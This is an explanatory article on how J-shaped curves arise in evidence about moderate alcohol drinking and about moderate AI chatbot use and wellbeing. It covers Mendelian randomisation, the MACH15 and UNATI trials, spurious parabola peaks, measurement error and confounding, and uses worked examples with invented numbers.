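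Older cohorts may be especially prone to this. *The relationship between alcohol use and dementia in adults* (Mewton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 studies of people over 60. Compared with abstainers, the relative risk of dementia was 0.78 for both occasional and light to moderate drinkers, and 0.62 for moderate to heavy drinkers. Former drinkers had about the same risk as lifelong abstainers, so people who quit before the study can't easily account for the result. But occasional drinkers again had the same reduction in risk as light to moderate drinkers, and few researchers believe that heavier drinking protects the brain best. Participants were 72 on average when the studies began, so many could already have been cutting down.

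### Why genes are weak evidence about shape

A Mendelian randomisation study normally estimates the average change in risk per extra drink across everyone. That single slope can't show whether risk falls at low intake and then rises at higher intake, as it does in a J-shaped curve.

The Chinese researchers went further by comparing six groups, but each group's average combined people with very different drinking habits. Men in the study drank about 100 g of alcohol a week on average, though very few had a drink or two every evening. About a third drank roughly 280 g a week, and the rest drank little or nothing.

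Suppose the J is real. In this example with invented numbers, a man's risk is 1.10 if he abstains, 1.00 if he drinks 100 g a week and 1.30 if he drinks 280 g. A genetic group in which nobody drinks has a risk of 1.10. A group that averages about 100 g, because two-thirds abstain and one-third drink 280 g, has a risk of 1.17. The genetic curve therefore rises from the first group to the second, even though any man who drank 100 g would have a lower risk than if he abstained.

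Millwood and colleagues reply that if abstaining were dangerous, the genetic slope should be flatter than the slope among drinkers alone, because moving from the low-drinking groups to the high ones would remove some of that danger while adding the danger of heavy drinking. For both kinds of stroke the two slopes were almost identical, as the table shows, which is good evidence against a large protective effect. It isn't conclusive, since the slope among drinkers comes from self-reports and could itself be confounded. For heart attacks the genetic slope was flatter (0.96 against 1.15), which could be due to a real dip or to chance.

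Where the ALDH2 variant is absent, genes alone don't separate people into abstainers, moderate drinkers and heavy drinkers. Researchers who want a curve have to group people by how much they drink and estimate a genetic effect within each group. Burgess (2024) explains in *Towards more reliable non-linear Mendelian randomization investigations* that this grouping can undo the random assignment of genes the method relies on, because people's drinking is settled long after their genes are.

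Among people who have ten drinks a week, those with genes that discourage drinking must have had some other push towards it, such as stress or friends who drink a lot. Those with genes that encourage drinking needed no such push. Within this group, genes are therefore correlated with stress and friends' drinking, although they aren't in the population as a whole, a distortion statisticians call collider bias.

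The most widely used technique, the residual method, is meant to avoid the problem by subtracting the part of each person's drinking that genes predict and sorting people by what is left. Biddinger and colleagues used it to draw their curve, in which risk rose at every level of drinking and faster at higher levels. But the subtraction works only if the genes change everyone's drinking by the same amount, which is unlikely when some people never drink.

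Critics tested these methods on outcomes that the exposure can't change, such as age. *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*, a study of body weight, vitamin D and LDL cholesterol, found that both the residual method and its intended replacement, the doubly-ranked method, produced false effects. The doubly-ranked method groups people with similar genes, ranks the people in each group by the exposure, and forms each slice from people of equal rank. The same study describes a retracted paper whose overall estimate was close to zero even though every slice showed a benefit, which would be impossible if all the estimates were causal.

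Wade, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in undertaking non-linear Mendelian randomization*, re-examined their own earlier finding of a J-shaped link between body mass index and death, and concluded that the J shape was probably an error. They had used sex as a "negative control", and other researchers objected that it is a poor test outcome because it may be related to body mass index. Wade, Timpson and colleagues (2024) replied in *Response to* that the point was reasonable and that the term "negative control" may have been unhelpful.

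Both sides accept that the residual method can give badly wrong results, but researchers still use the doubly-ranked method. Topiwala and colleagues, whose team includes Burgess, used it for their dementia curve and found no false effects on age or sex, but they acknowledge that their estimates are least precise at low doses, where a J-shaped curve would dip. The critics don't reject Mendelian randomisation itself, and one of them, George Davey Smith, co-wrote the 2019 Chinese study.

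So the average slopes in the British study are more trustworthy than its curve. The curve also depended on the choice of genetic variants. A second set, which the researchers trusted less because it showed signs of pleiotropy, gave no rise in cardiovascular risk until about 7 to 14 drinks a week and a slight dip in the risk of high blood pressure at modest intake.

### The American trial that stopped

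Researchers have randomly assigned people to drink, but mostly in small, short trials that measured blood chemistry. *Alcohol Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* summarises these trials, which confirmed that moderate drinking raises HDL cholesterol and found that it also lowers fasting insulin and fibrinogen, a clotting protein. Cutting down reduced blood pressure in heavier drinkers but not in people who had two drinks a day or fewer. These results do not show that moderate drinking prevents heart attacks.

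*Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)*, a registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a trial meant to test the effects of moderate drinking, mainly on cardiovascular disease and diabetes. The plan was to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 and over, all at high cardiovascular risk, to abstain or to drink about 15 g of alcohol a day for an average of six years. Participants would know which group they were in, but the people assessing the outcomes would not.

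The trial would have directly tested the left arm of the J by comparing a group that drank nothing with a group that had one drink a day. Two doses couldn't have shown the shape of the rest of the curve, and a benefit in people at high risk of a heart attack might not carry over to healthier people.

The trial's largest gap was cancer. The National Academies' review estimated that moderate drinking raises women's risk of breast cancer by 10%. If half the participants were women and 2% of the abstaining women developed breast cancer within six years, there would be about 39 cases among the abstaining women and 43 among the women who drank, a difference that chance alone often produces. The trial could therefore have shown fewer heart attacks and a net benefit while missing a real increase in cancer.

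The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended the trial in 2018, before it could answer the question. Alvarez-Mon, Martínez-Urbistondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages*, attribute this to concern about conflicts of interest. Alcohol companies had pledged most of the money, and NIH staff had courted them during the planning. The decision to stop the trial is therefore not evidence about alcohol's effects.

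### The Spanish trial

*A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* (Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues, 2026) describes UNATI, a larger trial now under way in Spain with funding from the European Research Council. It recruits men aged 50 to 70 and women aged 55 to 75 who have 3 to 40 drinks a week. Coaches contact everyone four times a year for four years. They encourage one group to give up alcohol and the other to follow a moderate Mediterranean pattern, which means drinking red wine with meals, spread over the week, and having at most 7 drinks a week for women or 14 for men.

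The main outcome is a combined count of deaths, cardiovascular events, cancers, cirrhosis, type 2 diabetes, depression, dementia, and injuries and infections that need hospital treatment. This avoids MACH15's narrow focus, but a fall in heart attacks could cancel out a rise in cancers. The researchers plan to analyse the more severe outcomes separately and would like to follow cancers for ten years.

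UNATI is a non-inferiority trial, so it tests whether advice to moderate is no worse than advice to abstain, within a set margin. In such a trial, if people don't follow the advice and both groups end up drinking similar amounts, their health will be similar too, and moderation will look safe even if it isn't. The researchers say they need the groups' alcohol intake to differ by at least 9 to 10 g a day after one year.

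So far, the trial is mostly comparing light drinking with slightly heavier drinking. *One-year change in average alcohol intake in the first participants* (Vázquez-Ruiz and Barbería-Latasa, 2026) reports one-year data for 1,170 people. The group advised to abstain and the moderation group differed by 6.2 g of alcohol a day, or about half a US drink. Men advised to abstain still drank 11.6 g a day, compared with 18.5 g in the moderation group. For women, the figures were 6.3 g and 12.2 g. The gap may widen, since coaches press for complete abstinence only from the sixth month.

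By June 2026 the trial had recruited just over 9,200 of its planned 10,000 participants and was due to close enrolment on 30 June, according to "la Caixa" Foundation's *What do we know about the relationship between alcohol, the Mediterranean diet* (2026). Anyone who joined that month will finish in 2030. The grant runs only until November 2028, according to the University of Navarra's *UNATI* page.

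Nobody in UNATI is advised to start drinking or drink more. The trial's results can therefore inform a 60-year-old who already has wine with dinner, but they can't show whether a lifelong abstainer would benefit from starting.

### Settled and disputed, outcome by outcome

The harm from heavy drinking is not in dispute. Im and colleagues estimate from genetic data that each additional 280 g of alcohol a week multiplies the risk of liver cirrhosis by 2.30. Alcohol also causes several cancers. Even Alvarez-Mon and colleagues, who include UNATI's leader and think moderate wine drinking may have benefits, accept that cancer risk rises with dose and doesn't follow a J-shaped curve. It is less clear how much quitting helps. There is sufficient evidence that it lowers the risk of cancers of the mouth and oesophagus, but not enough to say the same for breast cancer.

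Trials and genetic studies both show that alcohol raises blood pressure at higher doses. Moderate drinking now looks very unlikely to protect against strokes caused by bleeding. It also looks unlikely to protect against strokes caused by a blocked artery, but that evidence is less consistent. Some European genetic studies found no effect in either direction, and moderate drinkers had fewer such strokes in a cohort of 1.93 million English adults.

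Coronary heart disease is the main outcome still in dispute. Moderate drinkers had fewer heart attacks in the English cohort, which separated former drinkers from other non-drinkers, and short trials support a mechanism for such a benefit. Genetic estimates range from no effect to harm, but can't exclude a small dip in risk. The American Heart Association suggested in 2025 that confounding may explain the apparent benefit. The evidence on type 2 diabetes is similarly mixed. Some cohorts show J-shaped curves and trials have produced encouraging insulin results, but genetic studies have mostly found no clear effect.

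There is strong evidence that heavy drinking raises the risk of dementia and only weak evidence that light drinking lowers it, but no study has precisely measured the effect of one drink a day. Deaths from all causes combine all these outcomes, so the balance of benefit and harm may differ between a 35-year-old with little risk of a heart attack and a 70-year-old with a high risk, but no trial has measured that balance. Miguel Ángel Martínez-González, who leads UNATI, still says that nobody should start drinking for their health.

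## First check whether the curve really bends

Both sides of the alcohol dispute accept that moderate drinkers in most cohorts die less often than non-drinkers, but they disagree about why. For a newer habit such as AI use, the first question is whether the published curve really bends. A fitted curve can show a bend that isn't in the data, and errors in measuring use can create a bend or hide one.

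### A peak that isn't in the data

Suppose a survey sorts people into five levels of chatbot use, from 0 (none) to 4 (heaviest), and finds that average wellbeing rises quickly at first and then levels off, but never falls.

| Level of use | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Fitted parabola | 0.07 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 3.53 | 3.43 |

Researchers who suspect a curve usually fit a parabola, by adding the square of use to their equation. The computer then picks the parabola that passes closest to the points overall, which here is:

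wellbeing = 0.071 + 2.097 × use − 0.314 × use²

This parabola peaks where use is 2.097 ÷ (2 × 0.314), or about 3.3, and then declines. It fits very well by the usual standards, accounting for more than 99% of the variation between the five points, and the squared term is statistically significant (p = 0.02). A researcher could report an inverted U and advise people to stop at level 3, even though people at level 4 are the happiest in the survey.

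The curve declines because a parabola can't level off and stay level. Once it has bent enough to follow the flattening between levels 1 and 3, it has to come down again.

The same thing happens in reverse, and this matters more for claims about moderate use. If we reverse the wellbeing scores to 3.5, 3.4, 3, 2, 0, every step up in use goes with lower wellbeing, slightly at first and then steeply. The fitted parabola still rises at the start and peaks at about level 0.7. Light use would appear to help, purely because heavy users do so badly.

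A published study of AI use seems to have made this mistake. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) re-examined its survey of 188 pairs of creative workers and supervisors. The workers rated how much they used AI at work on a scale from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity a week later. The original paper reported that creativity peaked at moderate AI use. But 38% of the workers scored below 2 on the AI scale and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more, so the parabola mostly fitted the steep rise among people who hardly used AI. When Simonsohn dropped everyone below 2, the downturn at heavy use disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data. This criticism doesn't apply to the two experiments in the original paper.

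### Ways to test for a turn

The simplest remedy is to plot the raw data. A scatter plot of thousands of people is hard to read, so it helps to show the average outcome in narrow bands of use, along with the number of people in each band. A plot of the five averages above would show that the last one is the highest.

The next step is to fit a flexible curve. A spline, one common kind, joins many short curves end to end, so its shape at high use depends mainly on the heavy users. It should come with an uncertainty band, which shows how far the true curve could plausibly lie from the drawn one. If a line that never turns fits inside the band, the data are consistent with there being no turn. The AI and creativity paper printed its curve without a band, and when Simonsohn added one, a steady rise fitted easily inside it. Flexible curves are better for spotting a possible bend than for testing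 whether it is real, though, because the analyst has to choose how much to smooth, and one setting may show a dip that another removes.

In *With or Without U?*, the economists Lind and Mehlum (2007) formally test for a U shape by checking the slope of the fitted curve at both ends of the observed range. They object to the common practice of declaring a U whenever the squared term is significant and the turning point falls within the data. If the curve is a + b × use + c × use², its slope at any point is b + 2c × use. An inverted U needs a slope that is reliably positive at the lowest observed use and reliably negative at the highest. Equivalently, the confidence interval for the peak must lie entirely inside the range of the data.

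Lind and Mehlum tried this on a supposed inverted U between national income and inequality in 29 countries. Both terms of the parabola were clearly significant, but the slope at the high-income end was only just significant (p = 0.03) because the peak was close to the edge of the data.

Their test accounts for uncertainty in the fitted parabola but assumes that a parabola is the right shape. In the invented survey, the fitted slope is 2.10 at level 0 and −0.42 at level 4. With only five points, the second slope falls just short of significance (p = 0.07). If the same averages had come from a few hundred people at each level, with scores that typically varied by about a point, the test would have found a clear peak where none exists, so collecting more data makes this error worse.

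The two-lines test avoids assuming a shape. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, introduced it in a blog post, and the journal version, *Two Lines*, followed in 2018. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a break that divides low use from high use.
2. Fit one straight line to the people below the break and another to the people above it, without forcing the lines to meet.
3. Conclude that there is a U, or an inverted U, only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant.

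The test works even if neither side of the curve is straight, because a straight line still estimates the average slope over its part of the range. In the invented survey, wellbeing rises by 1.5 per level between levels 0 and 2, and by 0.1 between levels 3 and 4. Both slopes are positive, so there is no inverted U. The AI and creativity curve also failed the test (p = 0.81). In some of Simonsohn's simulations, tests based on parabolas were wrong every time, such as by finding a U in a logarithmic curve, which always rises.

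Choosing the break is the hard part. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves it to strengthen the weaker of the two lines at the expense of the stronger. The break is meant to help the test detect a turn, so it shouldn't be read as the best amount of AI use. An early version of the test gave false alarms about 20% of the time in one situation where the scores were much noisier on one side of the break. Using "robust" standard errors, which allow for uneven noise, fixed this.

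A curve may still turn even if it fails the two-lines test. If a survey has 5,000 light users and 40 heavy ones, the second line may be too uncertain to show a real decline. If many people report no use at all, the first line mostly compares them with people who use AI a little, so that comparison is worth checking directly.

### How little most people use

All these tests assume that the horizontal axis measures AI use accurately. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) reports AI use measured by Aura, a commercial monitoring app that parents had installed on the devices of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. Between September 2024 and April 2025, the app recorded when these young people typed into AI apps.

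About a third of them (2,072) used such an app. Among these users, the median was 0.18 minutes (11 seconds) a day, but the mean was 2.37 minutes because a few people used AI far more than the rest. Three-quarters of users averaged 0.84 minutes a day or less, while the heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes. The abstract refers to a small group above 40 minutes a day, but in the detailed results that figure applies to weekends, and the figure for the whole week is over 30 minutes. Both figures are the mean plus three standard deviations, so they don't show how many people are in the group.

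These figures make "moderate use" hard to define. A user at the mean uses AI much more than three-quarters of users do. A user at the median types for little more than a minute a week, which could hardly ease loneliness. If researchers split these users into three equal groups by usage, the "moderate" group in the middle would consist of people who barely use AI.

The heaviest user is about 16 standard deviations above the mean, and a point that far out strongly affects the whole right-hand side of a fitted parabola. A low wellbeing score from that one teenager may make the curve turn down at high use, and a high score may hide a real decline among the other heavy users. Refitting the curve without the top 1% of users shows whether its shape depends on them.

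Device records also have gaps. Maheux and colleagues missed AI use in a web browser or by voice, so a girl who talks to a chatbot aloud every night could count as a non-user. They believe this makes their estimates too low. Families who pay for a monitoring app may also differ from other families. Time in an AI app isn't the same as time spent on companionship. ChatGPT was by far the most popular app, and a child may open it for algebra, although 7 of the 17 apps with ten or more users were marketed as companions. The study didn't measure wellbeing, so it can't show how wellbeing varies with AI use.

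### When people estimate their own use

Most surveys have no device records, so they ask people to estimate their own use, which people do poorly. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports came within 5% of the logged screen time. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used a looser standard and found that about 60% of TikTok users roughly knew how long they spent on the app, while nearly all the others overestimated.

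Chatbot users may be no better at describing what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. They underestimated how often they asked AI to make personal judgements and decisions for them, and many were surprised when they saw the analysis.

Random errors in the measured dose tend to flatten a curve. Keogh, Strawbridge and White (2012), in *Effects of Classical Exposure Measurement Error on the Shape of Exposure-Disease Associations*, simulated cohorts of 15,000 people using several true curves, including a U and a J. As they added more error, the curves looked straighter and tests became less likely to detect a bend.

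The invented loneliness scores from the first section show how this happens. Suppose there are 100 people in each group. Twenty non-users say they are moderate users, 20 heavy users say the same, and 40 moderate users misreport, half as non-users and half as heavy users. The averages become:

| Companionship use | True loneliness | Loneliness by reported use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 38 |
| Moderate | 30 | 38 |
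| Heavy | 60 | 54 |

The curve no longer shows a benefit from moderate use, only harm from heavy use. A survey that finds no such benefit may therefore have missed a real one.

Errors in reported use can instead make a flat line look curved if they depend on how people feel. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review in which people who were more depressed or lonely reported their use less accurately. Suppose 1,000 people all spend 30 minutes a day with a chatbot. The 800 contented ones guess between 20 and 40 minutes, while the 200 lonely ones guess anything from nothing to two hours. Everyone who reports no use or very heavy use is lonely, so the survey shows a U-shaped link between use and loneliness even though all 1,000 people use the chatbot for the same amount of time.

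It isn't clear how common this is in practice. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* found that reported and logged social media use were only moderately correlated among 495 American adolescents. The averages were close when the questions covered the same three weeks as the logs, but not when they covered the past year. Shorter recall periods therefore help, but they miss people who use a chatbot in bursts.

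### Where "moderate" begins and ends

Papers often group minutes of use into categories, which are easy to read but hide differences within each category. Keogh and colleagues warn that the curve's apparent shape can depend strongly on the number of categories and where their boundaries lie. Categories can also make a J impossible to detect. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, which followed 1,195 Australian pupils, compared more than two hours of social media a day with less than one hour. It found slightly more depressive symptoms in the heavier group a year later. But "less than one hour" includes no use at all, so that comparison couldn't show whether light users did better than non-users.

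There is more room for error if researchers choose the boundaries after seeing the results. Take five groups of equal size with these invented wellbeing scores, which go up and down by chance:

| Minutes a day | 0 | 1–15 | 16–30 | 31–60 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 60 | 63 | 58 | 62 | 55 |

If "moderate" means 1 to 15 minutes, moderate users score three points above non-users. If it means 16 to 30 minutes, they score two points below, and if it means 1 to 30 minutes, they score half a point above. A researcher who tries all three and publishes only the first will report a benefit, perhaps without intending to mislead anyone. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* moved a single cut-off along a simulated dose and found that the estimated risk changed with it, especially near the extremes. This happened even with a million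 simulated people, so a large sample does not prevent the problem. Researchers can best guard against it by publishing their cut-offs before they collect the data, then showing how the results change when the cut-offs move.

### Social media as a practice case

Researchers have been drawing these curves for social media and screens for about a decade. The best-known early example is the 2017 "Goldilocks" study by Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein, the survey of 120,000 British 15-year-olds from the first section. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Moderate amounts of screen time may not be bad for teenagers’ well-being* (2017), wellbeing rose with screen time up to a point and then fell. On weekdays the turning point was 1 hour 40 minutes for video games and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers, and both were higher at weekends.

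The announcement gives those times to the minute with no margin of error, which makes them look more exact than they are. It also describes the link with overuse as small, at 1% or less, or a third as large as the link with regularly eating breakfast. Since 99.9% of the teenagers used some digital device every day, the left arm of each curve mostly compares different kinds of screen use. A teenager who played no games might have spent the evening on a phone.

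A much-discussed study of 2026 had a real group of non-users, at least for part of the day. Ben Singh and colleagues analysed surveys of 100,991 Australian pupils in grades 4 to 12, taken between 2019 and 2022. They sorted pupils by how much they said they used social media between 3 and 6 pm on weekdays. "Moderate" meant anything above zero and below 12.5 hours a week. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* (2026) describes the result as U-shaped. The main figures are odds ratios for low wellbeing compared with moderate users, with 95% confidence intervals:

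| Group | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest users, grades 7 to 9 | 3.13 (2.88 to 3.39) | 2.25 (1.86 to 2.72) |
| Non-users, grades 10 to 12 | 1.79 (1.41 to 2.27) | 3.00 (2.01 to 4.46) |

An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of low wellbeing are three times as high, not that low wellbeing is three times as common. If 10% of moderate users had low wellbeing, their odds would be 1 to 9. Three times those odds is 1 to 3, so 25% of the other group would have low wellbeing.

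The researchers compared the three groups directly, so this bend doesn't come from fitting a parabola. The intervals are also far from 1. But the two rows describe pupils of different ages, and a U needs both arms in the same group. *A 'Goldilocks' Effect for Online Teens?* (Brown, 2026) quotes the paper on this point. In grades 4 to 6, girls did best with no social media, and boys did about equally well with none or a moderate amount, so the youngest pupils show no left arm. Moderate users had the advantage from grade 7 to 9 onwards. Among the oldest boys, non-users fared worse than even the heaviest users, which is the reverse of a J. On this evidence, the bend is probably real for older pupils, but a single curve for all ages would describe few pupils.

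The definition of moderate use is the weakest part of the study. A school week has only 15 hours between 3 and 6 pm, so "moderate" ran from a minute or two to five-sixths of the available time. The study can't show whether pupils did best at ten minutes an afternoon or at two hours. A pupil who had football practice until six and then spent all evening on TikTok counted as a non-user.

Some coverage of the result left out these details. Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* gives the moderate range as "up to 12.5 hours/week" without mentioning the three-hour window. Good Morning America reported that the best amount was less than two hours a day. Salahi's *How much social media is 'OK' for kids?* does mention the window, and explains that the heaviest group spent about two and a half hours or more of each weekday afternoon on social media.

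Even a perfectly measured bend would not explain why the older non-users were doing badly. The survey linked use and wellbeing in the same year, and Brown notes that unhappy teenagers may avoid social media, or have strict parents who forbid it. Much of the data also comes from the pandemic, when being offline was unusually isolating. And being the only pupil in class without an account is different from being in a class where nobody has one. The curve can't show what would happen if either pupil started using social media, or whether a ban for everyone would help.

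### Checking a published curve

- Look for the raw averages and the number of people at each level of use. If the paper shows only a smooth line, ask what kind of curve the researchers fitted.
- Try to draw a line through the uncertainty band that never turns.
- See whether each arm has its own significant slope or group comparison. For a claim that moderate use helps, check the arm between no use and moderate use.
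- Convert "moderate" into minutes a day, and check which hours, devices and kinds of use it covers.
- Find out whether the figures come from logs or from memory, and over what period.
- Check whether the researchers set the cut-offs in advance, and whether the shape survives when they move them or drop the heaviest users.
- Make sure that both arms come from the same age group and sex.

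## How a J can appear when moderate use does no good

Even a curve that really bends doesn't show that moderate use helps anyone. In an invented survey of 1,000 people, for example, no amount of AI use affects wellbeing. Of them, 600 are well connected, with friends and family they see often, and each scores 7 out of 10 for wellbeing. The other 400 are isolated, and each scores 5.

| | Non-users | Moderate users | Heavy users |
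|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected (wellbeing 7) | 240 | 300 | 60 |
| Isolated (wellbeing 5) | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Share who are isolated | 45% | 21% | 67% |
| Average wellbeing | 6.09 | 6.58 | 5.67 |

Moderate users score 0.49 points higher than non-users and 0.91 points higher than heavy users. The assumption of no effect is plausible, at least over short periods. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant impact on people's social health after 21 days.

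This curve is J-shaped because isolated people are more likely than connected people both to use AI heavily (30% against 10%) and not to use it at all (50% against 40%). If isolation only led people to use AI more, average wellbeing would fall steadily from non-users to heavy users, and moderate use would look mildly harmful. Anyone who attributes a J to confounding therefore has to explain why heavy users and non-users are both worse off than moderate users, and the two explanations may have little in common.

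### Splitting up the non-users

Suppose the researchers ask the 440 non-users whether they have ever used AI, and 300 say they never have. Of these, 210 are well connected and 90 are isolated, and their average wellbeing is 6.40. The other 140 used AI and stopped. Only 30 of them are well connected and 110 are isolated, so their average is 5.43. Moderate users average only 0.18 points higher than the people who never used AI.

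The remaining 0.18-point gap disappears when we compare well-connected people with each other and isolated people with each other. Well-connected people score 7 whether they use AI moderately or have never used it, and isolated people score 5 in both groups. The gap arose only because 30% of never-users are isolated, compared with 21% of moderate users.

A gap of that size can hide real harm. If moderate use lowered every moderate user's wellbeing by 0.1, their average would drop to 6.48, still above the never-users' 6.40. A researcher who had removed the quitters but had not asked about isolation would then report a small benefit, even though moderate use had made every moderate user slightly worse off.

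Some alcohol researchers would classify quitters by their former dose instead of leaving them out. In this example, that can make the comparison more misleading. If AI again has no effect and all 140 quitters used to be moderate users, the enlarged moderate group averages 6.27, and moderate use appears to do harm. Most of the quitters are isolated, so they lower the average of whichever group they join.

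### Why people stop

People may give up AI companions quickly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 439 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, twice, about a year apart. By the second survey, about a quarter of them (108) had stopped using it. A researcher who ran only the second survey, and asked only about current use, would have grouped all 108 with people who had never tried the platform.

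People leave AI companions for more varied reasons than the sick quitters in alcohol research, who stopped drinking mainly because their health was failing. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a teenager who quit after "realizing I had spent the whole summer talking to AI". Another saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend, and some left out of frustration with Character.AI's censorship.

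*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a similar mixture among 16 young adults interviewed about their romantic AI companions. Some relied on the companion less once their exams were over or their social life picked up, and others left because it took up too much time. Seven had "broken up" with their companion, but five of the seven later went back, so the same person could be a user in a March survey and an ex-user in a June one.

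Forum posts and interviews can't show how common each reason for quitting is, and the reasons affect the curve differently. Someone who quits after a miserable summer lowers the non-users' average wellbeing and makes moderate use look better, while someone who quits after falling in love raises that average. A survey therefore needs to ask ex-users why they stopped. Knowing how they felt before they started also helps, because ex-users whose companion made them miserable would otherwise look the same as those who were already miserable when they turned to one.

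### Distress that drives heavy use

Heavy AI use may make people feel worse, or people may use AI heavily because they already feel bad. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. About a third used AI in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. People with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of doing so (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.15). With that ratio, if 30% of people without such symptoms used AI this way, about 42% of people with them would.

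In the survey, people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health at all, but they had 2.42 times the odds of using it heavily, for example every day. Some of the most distressed people would therefore appear at the heavy-use end of a graph even if AI had no effect on them. The survey had only 99 heavy users, so the estimate is rough, with a range of 1.49 to 3.95.

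Ueda and colleagues surveyed people only once, so AI use could have caused some of the distress. But people who had seen a counsellor only in the past also had higher odds of using AI this way (odds ratio 1.91), and few of them can have needed that counselling because of a chatbot. They might just be people who look for help wherever they can find it. Having nobody to confide in was not associated with more use, which doesn't fit the usual story of friendless people turning to chatbots.

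Repeated surveys give better evidence on whether distress or AI use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who felt less socially connected later increased their social chatbot use. On one of the study's two measures, more use also predicted more loneliness, so distress may explain only part of the right arm of the J. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* cites another study in which mental health problems led to later dependence on AI, but not the reverse.

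The most useful check is to measure distress before people start using AI, or before their use rises. If future heavy users were already unhappier than other users when they signed up, AI can't have caused that part of the gap. The same check is useful in trials that let people choose how much they use AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, randomly assigned 981 people to a kind of chatbot and conversation, but not to heavy or light use.

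### Non-users who lack access, skill or interest

Many non-users have never had much reason or opportunity to use AI. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), 54% of the 20,847 people surveyed in spring 2025 had never used it. The odds of daily use were 1.93 times as high for people with household incomes of $100,000 or more as for those below $25,000, and 2.95 times as high for people with a graduate degree as for those who hadn't finished high school. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, people outside the labour force had half the odds of using AI for their mental health.

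Money, education and work generally go with better wellbeing, so these differences make non-users look worse and can produce the left arm of a J. Skill with AI may add to this effect. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, surveyed 3,283 Chinese university students and found that those from better-off families used AI somewhat more often and felt more competent with it. Students who felt more competent also had fewer depressive symptoms. All these links were weak, about 0.1 SD or less.

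Other factors can outweigh this mechanism, as they did in Perlis and colleagues' study. Its daily users were richer and better educated than other people, but 32% of them had at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of the rest.

The left arm of the J may also change as AI spreads. When half the population has never used AI, non-users are a fairly ordinary group. If only one person in 50 had never used it, non-users might be as unusual as lifelong abstainers from alcohol are in most Western countries. Two surveys ten years apart could then show different left arms even if AI's effect on wellbeing had not changed.

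Researchers can check whether background differences produce the left arm of the J by asking non-users why they don't use AI and separating those who can't from those who aren't interested. They can also plot the curve only for people of similar income, age and education. If the left arm is much shallower in that group, background differences produced most of it in the full sample.

### Moderation as a sign of self-control

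People with good self-control may limit their chats with a companion to 20 minutes a day, and may also go to bed on time and turn up when friends expect them. They would probably do well without the chats. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates*, surveyed 1,142 Chinese students and found a correlation of −0.47 between self-control and dependence on AI, which included feeling uneasy without it. This supports the explanation only indirectly, since the study was mainly about coursework and measured dependence, not minutes of use. The students also rated themselves on both scales in one questionnaire, which can inflate a correlation.

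An old heart trial shows how strong this kind of bias can be. Starting in 1966, the Coronary Drug Project enrolled men who had already had a heart attack and gave 2,787 of them a placebo. In 1980 researchers reported that the men who took the placebo reliably were much more likely to survive than those who didn't. Adjusting for many known risk factors did not remove the difference. Taking the pills reliably was apparently a sign of other things, such as better health or steadier habits.

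Murray and Hernán eventually removed most of this bias, as they describe in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018). The original gap in five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points. Better handling of missed visits, together with adjustment for changes in the men's health and habits during the trial, cut it to 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. So researchers can sometimes deal with this bias, but a one-off survey of AI users lacks data comparable to what Murray and Hernán had, which was 39 measurements from the start of the trial, most of them updated at clinic visits every four months.

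An easier check is for researchers to include questions in the same survey about video games, television or some other habit that people can overdo. If moderate gamers and moderate television watchers are also happier than everyone else, then moderate AI users may be doing well because they are moderate people in general.

### Work and companionship in one number

Many surveys measure how often people use AI but not what they use it for. A "moderate user" may then be an accountant who checks formulas for 20 minutes a day, while some heavy users spend their evenings with an AI girlfriend. If accountants are happier than people without office jobs, and lonely people spend the most time with AI companions, the survey will show a J. But the left arm of that J reflects the difference between people with and without office jobs, so it isn't evidence about light use of AI companions.

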